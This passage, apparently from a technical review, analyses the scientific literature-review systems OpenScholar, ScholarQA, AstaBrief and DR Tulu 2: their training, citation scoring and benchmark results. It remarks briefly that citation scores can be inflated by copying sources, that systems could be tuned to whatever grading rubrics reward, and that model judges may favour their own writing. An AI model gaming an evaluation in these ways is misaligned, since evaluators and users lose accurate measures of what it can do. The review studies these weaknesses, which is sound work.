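The best argument for the comparison is that the same rules apply to experts and AI systems, but those rules may still favour the AI systems. OS-8B writes directly from the passages, so its wording is often close to the source, which makes the support easy for an automatic judge to detect. The experts searched for papers, wrote answers based on everything they knew, and copied a relevant paragraph from each paper they cited. The judge presumably was given only that paragraph, without any further evidence from elsewhere in the paper.

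Gao and colleagues showed that staying close to the source can greatly raise citation scores. When they copied the top retrieved passage and cited it, citation precision and recall were both 99.4%. They detected this with separate scores for fluency and correctness, because the copied text was unnaturally long and answered fewer of the questions. A high citation score therefore means little unless the answer is also good in other ways.

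Matching the experts on this measure is also not especially difficult. On the same questions, standard RAG with Llama 3.1 70B had an F1 of 41.4, and OS-70B reached 54.7. OS-70B probably doesn't cite the literature much better than scientists in the field do. More likely, the score measures whether a sentence closely follows the text it cites, which is valuable but only part of citing well. For example, the score doesn't depend on whether the right paper was chosen.

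The comparison shows that OS-8B's citations are far better than those of GPT-4o without search and, by the same standard, not obviously worse than the experts'. To find out how many are actually wrong, someone would have to check a sample by hand. The scientists who compared the answers were not asked to do this, and Asai and colleagues leave a detailed human analysis of citation accuracy to future work.

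### How ScholarQA links claims to quotations

OpenScholar's successor, ScholarQA, selects the evidence before it writes. As Singh and colleagues describe it, the system gathers the best passages from each paper, adds the abstract, and has a language model copy out the sentences that help answer the question. It drops any paper that has no such sentences. The model then plans the report's sections, assigns the quotations to them, and writes one section at a time, citing a source for each claim.

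A reader who clicks on a citation sees the paper's title and often the quotation behind the claim, which is quicker to check than a block of 250 words. The quotations are supposed to be verbatim, so a text search can confirm that they occur in the paper. The reader still has to judge whether they support the claim.

ScholarQA can also follow citations inside the quotations. If a quoted sentence credits a method to an earlier paper, the system gives the model that paper's abstract, which the model can then cite. This addresses OpenScholar's tendency to miss original papers and gives the model a real source for a name it might otherwise copy or recall without one.

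At first, Singh and colleagues allowed the model to use only the quotations. When the search found nothing suitable, the model summarized the quotations instead of answering. The experts' scoring lists also required background information for more than 30% of the computer science questions. The team therefore let the model write from memory when it lacked sources, and told it to label such text "LLM Memory".

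The label is more honest than an unmarked sentence and much better than an invented reference, but it can't show where the information came from. Ai2's *Making AI citations count with Asta* similarly explains that retrieval shows which papers a system found and cited, but not how training data shaped the model's knowledge, which is harder to trace. The label also depends on the model correctly recognizing which statements came from memory.

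### How often the sources support the claims

Singh and colleagues tested several systems on the 100 computer science questions from ScholarQABench. They followed Gao and colleagues' approach to precision and recall but used GPT-4o as the judge, with instructions adapted from AttrScore:

| System | Citation score |
|---|---|
| ScholarQA with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.1 |
| ScholarQA with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.1 |
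| STORM, which writes articles in the style of Wikipedia | 40.2 |
| OS-GPT4o | 25.9 |
| PaperQA2 | 25.3 |
| Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research | 25.2 |

ScholarQA scored about twice as high as OS-GPT4o, although some of its sentences have no citation. Starting from quotations probably helped, but the systems also use different language models and searches, so the test can't show how much. Singh and colleagues built ScholarQA, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

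OS-GPT4o's score of 25.9 is also much lower than the 39.5 that Asai and colleagues reported for the same questions. This gap of nearly 14 points is larger than the effect of OpenScholar's final check. Singh and colleagues ran their own evaluation, so both the judge and the answers may have changed. Citation scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same judge and procedure.

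A better citation score doesn't necessarily mean a better report. ScholarQA's citation score was four points higher with Claude 3.5 than with Claude 3.7, but the team preferred the Claude 3.7 reports in 17 of 18 blind comparisons.

Other studies measure support differently, so their numbers vary. Yue and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation by Liu, Zhang and Liang, in which sources fully supported only 52% of the statements from search engines that write their own answers. The 7% that Sun and Peng found for their searching agent in 2026 counts only outright contradictions. A claim can lack full support without contradicting its source, so their figure doesn't prove that newer systems are several times more reliable.

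Singh and colleagues read 383 neutral or negative comments from ScholarQA users, and incorrect or missing references were the second most common complaint, after requests for more detail. One user looked up the first citation in a report and pointed out that the source said rabbits, not rats, can obtain cholesterol from their diet.

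## Training the 8-billion-parameter model

Asai and colleagues trained their own generator for OS-8B to avoid depending on commercial language models, which are expensive to run and can change at any time. OS-8B costs about 0.3 cents per computer science question at a hosting company's prices for open models, compared with 1 cent for OS-70B and 5 cents for OS-GPT4o.

The main obstacle to training the model was a shortage of suitable examples. Existing training data for scientific text mostly consists of tasks that involve a single paper and no search. Scientists spent an average of 56 minutes on each answer they wrote for ScholarQABench. At that rate, writing 10,000 examples by hand would take one person about five years of full-time work. The team instead had OpenScholar write them, with Llama 3.1 70B as the generator.

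### From abstracts to answers

Asai and colleagues sampled a million abstracts from peS2o and looked up details such as each paper's year and citation count. From these they randomly chose 10,000 papers published after 2017. The preprint also says they selected the most cited papers, so citation counts may have affected the selection. Llama 3.1 70B then used each abstract to generate questions that might take several papers to answer. For example, it might generate "How do methods for correcting motion in brain scans compare?" from an abstract about a camera that tracks head movement.

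OpenScholar then answered each question with its full pipeline, and the team kept the first draft, the criticisms, the revisions and the final answer. According to the released model's page, *Llama-3.1_OpenScholar-8B*, the training data comes from version 2 of peS2o, which ends in January 2023. This cutoff matters less than it would for a model that answers from memory, because the generator receives newer findings in the retrieved passages.

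A question based on an abstract nearly always has at least one relevant paper. Real users also ask about things nobody has studied, or ask questions that contain a false assumption. The training data probably includes few cases where the best answer is that the literature doesn't settle the matter.

### Two filters

Text from a language model can contain invented facts, repeat itself, or fail to follow part of the instructions. A small model trained on such text learns these faults too, so the team filtered the answers in two steps, using Llama 3.1 70B to judge them.

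In the first step, Llama compared the first draft with the final answer, and the team kept the one it selected (the first draft in about 20% of cases). In the second, Llama gave that answer two scores on a five-point scale, one for organization and one for factual precision and citation accuracy. The team discarded any answer that scored below 4.5 on either.

### Three tasks for one model

The generator has to criticize and revise drafts as well as write them, so the team turned each run of the pipeline into examples of all three tasks:

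| Task | Input | Text the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | the question | the finished answer |
| Criticizing | the first draft | the list of criticisms |
| Revising | a draft and one criticism | the next draft |

The input presumably also includes the retrieved passages, which the preprint's notation for these tasks leaves out.

For the first task, the model learns to write in one attempt what the larger model produced after up to three revisions. Asai and colleagues report that training on the intermediate texts also helped small models write more effective criticisms.

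### The mixture and the training

A model trained only on literature reviews may get worse at other things, such as following unusual instructions. The team therefore took half of its 130,135 training examples from an early version of Tülu 3, Ai2's general collection of instructions and responses. The scientific half combines the pipeline's output with SciRIFF, an existing collection of tasks on scientific papers, and with fact-checking and yes-or-no questions the team generated from abstracts of highly cited papers. The team made sure the existing collections included nothing from PubMedQA, SciFact or QASA, three older sets of questions that ScholarQABench reuses.

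Simpler tasks must make up a good part of the scientific half of the training data. Each question produces at most five examples: an answer, a list of criticisms and three revisions. If Llama wrote one question per abstract, the pipeline produced at most 50,000 examples before filtering, but the scientific half contains about 65,000.

The training method, supervised fine-tuning, continues next-word prediction on chosen examples. For an input x and a target text made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

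L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token, given the input and the target text so far. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total. The formula treats every token of the target as correct, so training also pushes the model to reproduce any wrong numbers in the training answers.

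The team started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and went through the training examples twice. The maximum length during training was 10,000 tokens. Ten passages take up about 3,300 tokens, which leaves plenty of room for a question and an answer. But if several criticisms each led to ten more passages, the input could exceed the limit. The training may therefore have included few of the longest inputs that the feedback loop can produce.

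### How much the training helps

In the ablation on the 100 computer science questions, Asai and colleagues replaced the trained model with the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B and left the rest of OpenScholar unchanged. The table also includes their result for standard RAG with the ordinary model:

| Version | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, standard RAG | 46.7 | 26.1 |
| Ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, rest of OpenScholar | 49.4 | 42.3 |
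| OS-8B | 51.3 | 47.9 |

Training the model raises citation F1 by 5.6 points, on top of the 16.2 points gained from the rest of OpenScholar. For correctness, the rest of OpenScholar adds 2.7 points and training adds 1.9, a gain small enough to be due to chance with only 100 questions.

Asai and colleagues call the gap between the trained and ordinary models significant, and conclude that high-quality training data from the field is key to building small, specialized models. The results support the weaker claim that training improves citations. For someone with limited time, setting up the reranker is a better first step, since removing it lowered OS-8B's citation F1 by 19.7 points.

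The ablation may understate the benefit of training because the ordinary model could improve its drafts with the feedback loop, which the training was meant to make unnecessary. The gap between the models might be larger without the loop, but the preprint reports results without it only for the trained model. Training also helped the model handle more passages, a benefit that a test with ten passages can't measure.

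The ablation removes all the training at once, so it doesn't show which parts helped. The gain might come mostly from the finished answers, and the strict filters might matter a lot or hardly at all.

### Errors that the filters can miss

Llama 3.1 70B wrote the questions, answers, criticisms and revisions, and then judged the results. As with self-feedback, it may miss mistakes caused by its own misreading. For example, if it misreads a passage about sedated children as evidence that camera tracking works without sedation, it may repeat the mistake when it criticizes the draft and scores the answer, so that the wrong answer enters the training data with a high score.

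Language models may also favour their own writing. Asai and colleagues had experts write the reference answers and scoring lists for ScholarQABench, partly because model-written references can give an unfair advantage to models from the same family. The preprint also quotes a sample question from someone who plans to generate and filter training data with GPT-4o and worries that it "may favor its own generation". The team's training data carries the same risk, though with a model other than GPT-4o.

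Evaluator models are less reliable without a human-written answer for comparison, so in their tests the team also limited automatic scores for writing quality to questions that had one. They couldn't do this in the filtering because none of the 10,000 abstracts came with such an answer.

A high overall score can also hide errors in individual claims. Wu (2026), in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, split the reports of AI research systems into separate claims and checked each against the retrieved evidence. Strong systems left out key evidence and attributed claims to the wrong sources, even when their scores on general criteria remained stable. Wu then replaced the report-writing component in three systems with one that first extracts facts from the sources, then drafts each section from those facts. Unsupported claims fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, while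 overall quality stayed largely the same. Wu did not test OpenScholar's filters, but they also rely on overall scores, so they could well let similar errors through.

OS-8B gets most of its facts from the passages retrieved at question time, so a wrong statement about brain scans in one training answer will rarely resurface. It is a bigger concern if many training answers slightly overstate what their sources support, because the model will learn to do this on any subject.

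How often the 8B model inherits errors from its training answers is unknown. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that OpenScholar's answers can contain factual errors and unsupported statements, particularly with the 8B model, but attribute this to the model's limited scientific knowledge and limited ability to follow instructions. Experts could check a sample of the training answers, which the team has released, to separate inherited errors from the model's own.

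More automated methods are also becoming available. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that the company Goodfire had used Ai2's open training materials to trace a language model's unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. Goodfire then tested targeted fixes that preserved the model's broader improvements. Similar work should be possible on OS-8B because the model and its training data are public.

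### AstaBrief-8B: real questions and two judges

Ai2 took a different approach to training data for AstaBrief-8B, released in October 2026. The model receives a question and excerpts from papers found by a separate search, then writes a complete report with citations in one pass. According to *Open-sourcing AstaBrief, the fast report-generation model in Asta* (Wiggers, 2026), scientists using Ai2's research assistant rarely type simple keywords. They often ask for a comparison of approaches restricted to a particular method, population or setting, and many return to the reports later. Questions generated from abstracts are unlikely to have so many conditions.

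AstaBrief starts from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. PyTorchKR's *AstaBrief, Ai2가 공개한, 과학 문헌 인용 보고서를 Claude 기반 모드보다 3.5배 빠르게* (2026), a detailed Korean account of the release, reports that training used 39,500 examples for supervised fine-tuning, then 6,600 for direct preference optimization (DPO).

DPO uses pairs of answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, describe each example as a question x, a chosen answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. The standard loss is

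L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a fixed copy made before this stage. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly changes from the copy affect the loss. At first the two models are identical, so the difference in the square brackets is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the difference to 10, the loss falls to 0.31. Training reduces the loss by making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

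DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, while supervised fine-tuning uses only examples of what to write. OpenScholar's first filter produced similar pairs of drafts, but the team trained only on the preferred draft in each pair.

For AstaBrief's second training stage, Ai2 collected real user questions and two reports for each. Seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote the reports, some with ScholarQA's multi-step procedure and some in a single step, according to Ai2's model page, *AstaBrief-8B*. Two of the seven, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, judged every pair, and Ai2 kept only the pairs on which they agreed. Ai2 reports 95% agreement between the judges and human preferences.

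This reduces the risk of inherited errors in two ways. The reports come from several models, so no single model's errors dominate, and a judge that favours its own report needs the other judge to agree. But both judges also wrote some of the reports, and they may share a preference, such as for longer ones. Even when the judges agree with people about which report is better, some of its citations may be wrong.

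Ai2 trained the model offline, on a fixed set of pairs. Online methods have the model write new answers during training and form new pairs from them. Zhang and colleagues note that recent research favours online methods, although generating and judging the answers is expensive. Ai2 also considered reinforcement learning, which it had used for DR Tulu, but rejected it as unstable and costly. According to PyTorchKR, Ai2 spent most of the project's time selecting and filtering examples.

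### AstaBrief's speed, results and limits

AstaBrief now runs as the Fast mode of Asta's report feature, which also has a Thinking mode that uses Claude in several steps. Including the search, a report takes an average of 51.1 seconds in Fast mode and 178.5 seconds in Thinking mode. Institutions can run AstaBrief on their own computers, so they don't have to send questions about unpublished research to an outside company.

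On SQABench-CS2, Ai2's successor to OpenScholar's computer science questions, AstaBrief scored about as well as Thinking mode and DR Tulu. On DeepScholarBench, which Ai2 did not build, it had the lowest average of the three. Its citation precision there was 45, compared with 61 for Thinking mode and 63 for DR Tulu.

Model size can't fully explain this weakness, since DR Tulu also starts from Qwen3-8B. Thinking mode selects quotations before writing, and DR Tulu can search again when it lacks evidence, but AstaBrief does neither. The difference in training may also matter. Ai2 reports that it could drop the intermediate steps without losing performance, but the outside test suggests that these steps help with citations.

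Ai2 finished most of the training and testing in 2025 and has not repeated the full evaluation against current models. It presents the results as evidence for its design choices, which is a reasonable way to read them. PyTorchKR points out further limits:

- Ai2 removed questions in other languages from the training data, so performance outside English is unknown.
- Like ScholarQA, the model can add statements labelled "LLM Memory", which readers have to check separately.
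- The recommended instructions fix the current year as 2025, which could confuse the model when a question concerns recent work.

### Learning without another model's answers

OS-8B and AstaBrief both learn by distillation, meaning that they train on text from other models. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (Wiggers, 2026) describes a research agent with 4 billion parameters that Ai2 trained by reinforcement learning instead of distillation from a larger model.

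Training a search agent used to be expensive because the agent may search hundreds of times in one attempt. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues replaced live web searches during training with searches of local document collections. In their comparison, this cut the cost of searching from $4,548 to $17.52, and the agent performed as well on the live web as one trained on it. The finished agent outscored all previous open research agents on nine of ten benchmarks.

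DR Tulu 2's training still depends on another model, because an AI research agent wrote the training questions and the checks for the answers, based on documents in the collection. DR Tulu 2 can't copy faulty sentences from a larger model's reports, but training rewards it for any wrong answer that a check accepts.

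## Results on ScholarQABench

Asai and colleagues built ScholarQABench to test whether a system can combine findings from several papers. Most earlier tests used multiple-choice questions or questions that one paper could answer, which are easy to score but measure this ability poorly. ScholarQABench includes three older question sets that require one paper per question and four new ones that usually require several.

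| Set | Field | Questions | What experts supplied | Automatic scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Biomedicine | 208 | True or false | Correctness, citations |
| PubMedQA | Biomedicine | 843 | Yes or no | Correctness, citations |
| QASA | Computer science | 1,375 | A written answer | Correctness, citations |
| ScholarQA-CS | Computer science | 100 | A list of required points | Correctness, citations |
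| ScholarQA-Bio | Biomedicine | 1,451 | The question only | Citations |
| ScholarQA-Neuro | Neuroscience | 1,308 | The question only | Citations |
| ScholarQA-Multi | Computer science, physics, biomedicine | 108 | A full answer with citations | Citations, writing quality |

The four new sets contain 2,967 questions, but 2,759 (93%) come without an answer, so the team could score only the citations for those. Only 108 questions have full expert answers. The 208 long answers mentioned in the preprint's abstract presumably include the 100 lists of required points.

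The three older sets originally came with the relevant paper or a small collection of abstracts. Asai and colleagues removed these texts, so a system has to find its own evidence. They also dropped every item whose answer was "maybe" or "not enough information". This simplifies scoring, but a system that tends to give definite answers to open questions loses no points for it.

### How experts wrote the new questions

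Six experts wrote the biomedicine and neuroscience questions, about 460 each on average. They picked papers in their field, often reviews, and for each paper wrote up to ten questions that its authors might have had during their research. One sample question in their instructions is about the molecular mechanisms by which chronic inflammation contributes to colon cancer. A question about how well a drug worked in a particular trial would not qualify, because a single paper answers it. The experts did not have to check whether their questions have an answer, which is realistic, but citation scores don't measure whether a system recognizes a question that the literature doesn't answer.

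For the mixed set, doctoral students and more senior researchers wrote the questions and answers. They could use ordinary search engines but not language models. Some physics answers took well over an hour.

The computer science questions came from people with doctorates in the field and cover subjects from networks and algorithms to human–computer interaction. Other experts listed what a good answer should contain. They spent about 40 minutes per question searching the literature without language models, wrote each point in one to four sentences, and added supporting quotations. They then read four AI-written answers and could revise their list. The final lists have 4.4 points on average. A point is a "must-have" if an answer without it would be misleading or incomplete, and otherwise a "nice-to-have".

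### How the computer science score works

A language model grades each answer. (The preprint prints its name as "GPT4o-turbo", probably a slip for GPT-4 Turbo.) For each required point, it gives a mark from 0 to 1 for how fully the answer covers the point. It also grades four general qualities, namely length, expertise, citations and excerpts from the sources. If sᵢ is the mark for point i, wᵢ is that point's weight, and g is the combined mark for the general qualities, the correctness score is

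score = 100 × (0.4g + 0.6 × Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ)

A must-have has a weight of 2 and a nice-to-have a weight of 1.

Suppose the question is how machine learning can correct motion in brain scans after the scan is over. Here is an invented list of points, with marks for an invented answer:

| Required point | Type | Weight | Mark | Weight × mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training needs pairs of sharp and blurred images | must-have | 2 | 1 | 2 |
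| Some methods use the finished image, others the scanner's raw data | must-have | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A network may add anatomical details that do not exist | must-have | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Public datasets allow comparisons between methods | nice-to-have | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Methods differ in computing time | nice-to-have | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The answer earns 6 of 8 weighted marks, or 45 of the 60 points available for content. The preprint doesn't give the split of the other 40 points among the general qualities, so this example uses 10 for each, as an assumption. If the answer gets full marks for length and citations, 8 for expertise and none for excerpts, it gains 28 points, for a total of 73.

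Without its citations, the same text would score 63. Leaving out one must-have would lower the score by up to 15 points. False statements have no fixed penalty, though the grader might consider them under expertise. Despite its name, the correctness score mainly measures how much of the expected content an answer covers and how well it documents that content.

### Correctness on the computer science questions

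Asai and colleagues tested each language model without search, with standard RAG, and as OpenScholar's generator (for the 8B model, this means their own trained version). The estimated cost per question is in brackets:

| Language model | No search | Standard RAG | OpenScholar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9 ($0.0001) | 46.7 ($0.0001) | 51.1 ($0.003) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.9 ($0.0004) | 48.5 ($0.0004) | 52.5 ($0.01) |
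| GPT-4o | 45.0 ($0.006) | 52.4 ($0.01) | 57.7 ($0.05) |

They also tested two competitors. PaperQA2, from the research organization FutureHouse, uses a language model to rank and summarize evidence before it answers. With GPT-4o for all three steps, it scored 45.6. Perplexity Pro, a commercial service that answers questions from web searches, scored 40.0.

The leads usually quoted from the *Nature* version, 6.1% over GPT-4o and 5.5% over PaperQA2, match these scores for OS-8B (51.1 − 45.0 = 6.1 and 51.1 − 45.6 = 5.5). They are differences in points on a 0-to-100 scale and apply only to these 100 computer science questions. The preprint's abstract gives leads of 5% and 7%, which do not match its own table.

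OS-8B's six-point lead over GPT-4o is also fairly small in terms of content. With 4.4 required points per question, covering one more adds about 14 points to the score on average, so the lead is equivalent to less than half a required point per question.

Standard RAG with GPT-4o scored 1.3 points higher than OS-8B. This difference is too small to mean much with 100 questions, but it shows that OS-8B's advantage over GPT-4o without search disappears once GPT-4o gets the same passages. OS-8B still costs less than a third as much, and anyone can download it.

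Search with a single draft added between 3.6 and 7.4 points, depending on the language model, and OpenScholar's other components added another 4.0 to 5.3. Both gains appeared with all three models, so they are less likely to be due to chance than a gain with only one model would be, although the three tests share the same questions and lists.

### What an answer costs

PaperQA2 cost between $0.30 and $2.30 per question, depending on how many PDFs it processed, which is 100 to almost 800 times as much as OS-8B. OS-GPT4o cost $0.05 per question, at most a sixth as much as PaperQA2, although both use GPT-4o.

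The lower cost figures are rough. Asai and colleagues ran the Llama models on their own machines, so they had to estimate those costs. Their estimates are the same with and without retrieved passages, although a hosting company would charge for the extra text. For Perplexity Pro, they divided the monthly price of $20 by the maximum of 9,000 questions, which gives 0.2 cents per question. A subscriber who asks ten questions a day would pay nearly 7 cents per question, which is more than an OS-GPT4o answer costs.

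The cost estimates for OpenScholar also seem to leave out the machine that holds the search index. A university that asks 10,000 questions a year would pay $30 to run OS-8B's language model at these rates. Keeping hundreds of gigabytes of embeddings in memory all year would almost certainly cost more.

### Results on single papers

On the three older sets, search itself often made more difference than the rest of OpenScholar:

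| Set | Language model | No search | Standard RAG | OpenScholar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 75.2 | 76.4 |
| PubMedQA | Llama 3.1 70B | 69.5 | 77.4 | 79.6 |
| PubMedQA | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 75.1 | 74.8 |
| SciFact | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.8 | 75.5 | 76.0 |
| SciFact | Llama 3.1 70B | 76.9 | 78.2 | 82.1 |
| SciFact | GPT-4o | 77.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| QASA | Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 18.6 | 23.0 |
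| QASA | Llama 3.1 70B | 13.7 | 22.7 | 23.4 |
| QASA | GPT-4o | 21.2 | 18.3 | 18.7 |

Scores on PubMedQA and SciFact are the percentage of correct answers. Search raised all three models' PubMedQA scores by 8 to 14 points, while the rest of OpenScholar added at most 2.2 points and slightly lowered GPT-4o's score. Revision can do little to improve a yes-or-no answer. On SciFact, OS-8B scored lower than GPT-4o without search (76.0 against 77.8), but the test used 208 claims, so each score has a margin of error of five or six points.

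GPT-4o did worse on QASA with search than without it. QASA is scored with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, with gaps allowed. So an answer that makes the same point in different words scores poorly. Asai and colleagues point out that such scores correlate weakly with human judgments of long answers, but they kept ROUGE-L for QASA because the dataset's creators use it.

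GPT-4o's drop may therefore reflect a change in wording or length. Search may also have made its answers worse, since QASA's questions ask about details of one particular paper. Without that paper, the model may not be able to tell which one a question concerns, and passages from similar papers could mislead it. But both Llama models improved with search, so it doesn't harm every model.

### Writing quality and citations

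On the 108 mixed questions, the evaluator model Prometheus compared each answer with the expert's and rated its organization, coverage and relevance from 1 to 5. OS-GPT4o had the highest average, 4.51, compared with 4.03 for standard RAG with the same model. With the Llama models, OpenScholar scored lower than standard RAG. OS-8B averaged 4.12, compared with 4.22 for standard RAG with the 8B model, and OS-70B averaged 4.03, compared with 4.24 for standard RAG with the 70B model. Perplexity Pro averaged 4.15, slightly higher than OS-8B.

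These ratings are weak evidence either way. Asai and colleagues found that Prometheus and human experts gave the same rating only about half the time. Most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings, such as 4 and 5, but most of the systems' scores also fall between 4 and 5. For coverage, the correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.10 for OS-GPT4o's answers and 0.15 for OS-8B's. For relevance, it was zero or negative.

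PaperQA2 had a higher citation F1 than OS-8B in biomedicine (56.7 against 50.8) and on the mixed questions. Their scores were about the same on the other two new sets. The preprint claims that OpenScholar outperforms PaperQA2 "by a large margin", which is true for correctness and cost but not for citations.

### Rewards for citations and excerpts

The general criteria favour systems that cite and quote. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that systems without citations or excerpts tend to score lower even when they do well on everything else. These criteria account for up to 40 points, so a difference of 0.15 in the general mark would produce OS-8B's entire lead over GPT-4o even if both covered the required points equally well. The preprint doesn't report separate scores for the general criteria and the required points.

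Perplexity Pro probably lost correctness points because its answers lacked excerpts from the sources it cited. It scored 40.0 on correctness, below the 41.9 of Llama 3.1 8B without search, although Prometheus rated its answers much higher (4.15 against 3.79). A paid search service seems unlikely to cover less of the literature than a small model that has no search. Perplexity had no API at the time, so the team saved its answers from the web page and could not retrieve the text behind its citations.

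Citation F1 already measures documentation, and does so more rigorously than the correctness score. Rewarding documentation is reasonable because scientists have limited use for answers nobody can check, but counting citations again under correctness makes it harder to tell whether a system's answers are more accurate or only include more documentation. This affects the comparison between OpenScholar and standard RAG less, since both supply passages with their answers.

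Asai and colleagues set the weights by judgment and acknowledge that they need refinement. They also warn that developers could instruct future systems to include whatever the lists tend to reward, such as background and open challenges, without improving the answers.

### Lists that AI answers may have influenced

Before finalizing their lists, the experts read four answers, which came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Perplexity Pro and an unpublished system built on Claude 3.5. They had 20 to 50 minutes to read the answers and complete the list, and could paste text from the answers as supporting quotations. An expert could therefore take a point they would not have thought of from a chatbot's answer and quote that answer as evidence for it.

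In defence of this method, the experts had to write a first list unaided, and even a specialist can forget something in 40 minutes. Any bias would also tend to help GPT-4o and Perplexity Pro, two of OpenScholar's competitors. OS-GPT4o might benefit too because it uses GPT-4o, but OS-8B does not. If the flaw has any effect, it probably makes OS-8B's lead over GPT-4o look smaller. Scoring the answers against the experts' first lists would settle the question, if the team kept them.

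The grader could have a similar effect. Asai and colleagues avoided model-written reference answers, but an OpenAI model graded the systems' answers. If that model scores GPT-4o's style more highly, the bias would again work against OS-8B and could exaggerate its 6.6-point gap with OS-GPT4o.

Experts also differ in what they consider necessary. For ten of the questions, two experts each made a list, and the team scored the four AI answers to each question against both lists. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.79 for the full score but only 0.60 without the general criteria. The full-score correlation is higher partly because the general criteria are the same in both cases. The 0.60 figure is therefore a better guide to how much the results depend on the choice of expert, though the estimate is rough because it comes from only ten questions with four answers each.

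### Whether PaperQA2 had a fair test

PaperQA2 works from PDFs that the user supplies, and its developers did not release their own collection. Asai and colleagues ran the official code on PDFs of papers found through OpenScholar's search and Semantic Scholar. They could not access paywalled papers, which they acknowledge may have limited PaperQA2's performance.

Neither system had the full text of paywalled papers, but OpenScholar could still use their abstracts, while PaperQA2 presumably received nothing if there was no free PDF. PaperQA2 also had to work with papers that another system had chosen, which may have helped or hurt it. The test therefore does not measure what PaperQA2 can do with its developers' own collection.

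Answer length may also have affected the scores. On the mixed questions, PaperQA2's answers were less than a third as long as OS-8B's. If its computer science answers were similarly short, they had less room for the 4.4 required points. A user who wants a brief, well-supported answer might not mind, but that answer would score lower. So the 5.5-point lead is decent evidence that OS-8B covers more of what the experts asked for, but weaker evidence that it is better at finding or understanding papers.

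### From ScholarQA-CS to ScholarQA-CS2

All these results are for systems from 2024. According to Ai2, the computer science set later evolved into ScholarQA-CS2, one of 11 tests for AI research assistants in Ai2's AstaBench collection. The others cover tasks such as finding papers, running code and analysing data.

As Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025), in *AstaBench*, explain, ScholarQA-CS2 uses real questions from scientists. One example asks how researchers usually evaluate diversity in recommendation systems. There are 100 questions for testing and another 100 for development. A language model gives each answer four scores:

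- Coverage of the answer
- Precision of the answer
- Coverage of its citations
- Precision of its citations

The final score averages the four scores, so citations make up half of it. Scoring the answer's precision should discourage padding, which the original scoring did little to prevent.

AstaBench also addresses the problem seen with PaperQA2, that unequal access to papers can distort a comparison. It provides a shared search tool that returns only papers published before a fixed date, 1 May 2025 for this set. Ai2's systems, OpenScholar and general-purpose agents all used this tool, while commercial services searched their own collections.

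The following table gives a selection of the results. ReAct is a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools.

| System | Language model | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA with tables | o3 | 88.7 | $2.93 |
| ScholarQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7 | $0.13 |
| Elicit | not given | 85.5 | not given |
| FutureHouse Crow | several small models | 81.1 | $0.11 |
| ReAct | GPT-5 | 79.8 | $0.37 |
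| OpenAI Deep Research | o3 or o4-mini version | 79.4 | $1.80 |
| ScholarQA | GPT-4o mini | 78.5 | $0.012 |
| OpenScholar | OS-8B's trained model | 58.0 | $0.004 |
| ReAct | GPT-4o | 53.3 | $0.10 |

Bragg and colleagues, who list OpenScholar as OpenSciLM, report a score of 58.0, with a 95% margin of error of 2.6 points. This score is not comparable with the 51.1 from the original set, because the questions and scoring differ. Among the tools built for literature questions, only You.com's research service scored lower, at 55.0. OpenScholar cost the least of all the systems and scored highest among those whose code and language model are both public. Ai2's later DR Tulu, which is also open, scored far higher in its developers' own tests.

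Progress in language models explains part of the gap. With the same agent and search tool, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 raised the score from 53.3 to 79.8. OpenScholar's best-known result, its lead over GPT-4o, is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with newer models.

But an old model can still do well with a better procedure. With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, ScholarQA scored 78.5 for just over a cent per question, which is 20 points more than OpenScholar for less than a cent extra. Much of the difference probably comes from ScholarQA selecting quotations before it writes, since Bragg and colleagues attribute the high scores of ScholarQA, Elicit and SciSpace to their citations. Ai2 built both ScholarQA and the benchmark, but Elicit and SciSpace are independent products and scored within a few points of ScholarQA.

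Crow and Falcon, two agents from PaperQA2's developer, FutureHouse, have also overtaken OpenScholar on this measure, scoring 81.1 and 77.6. The ranking changed quickly, but this doesn't prove that the earlier comparison was unfair, because the two agents use newer language models than PaperQA2 did in the 2024 test.

These scores are more than a year old. The newest model in the comparison, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. Even then, the test could barely separate the best systems. ScholarQA scored between 85.9 and 87.7 with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each score had a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

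Finding papers was much harder than writing about them. On AstaBench's paper-finding test, which takes some of its queries from OpenScholar's users, the best agent scored 39.7. Ai2 chose queries that its own search tool had performed poorly on, so the score understates how well that tool works in everyday use.

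## Comparison with answers written by experts

Asai and colleagues had experts compare OpenScholar's answers with the full answers that experts had written for 108 mixed questions, because automatic scores can't show which answer a scientist would rather read.

### How the study worked

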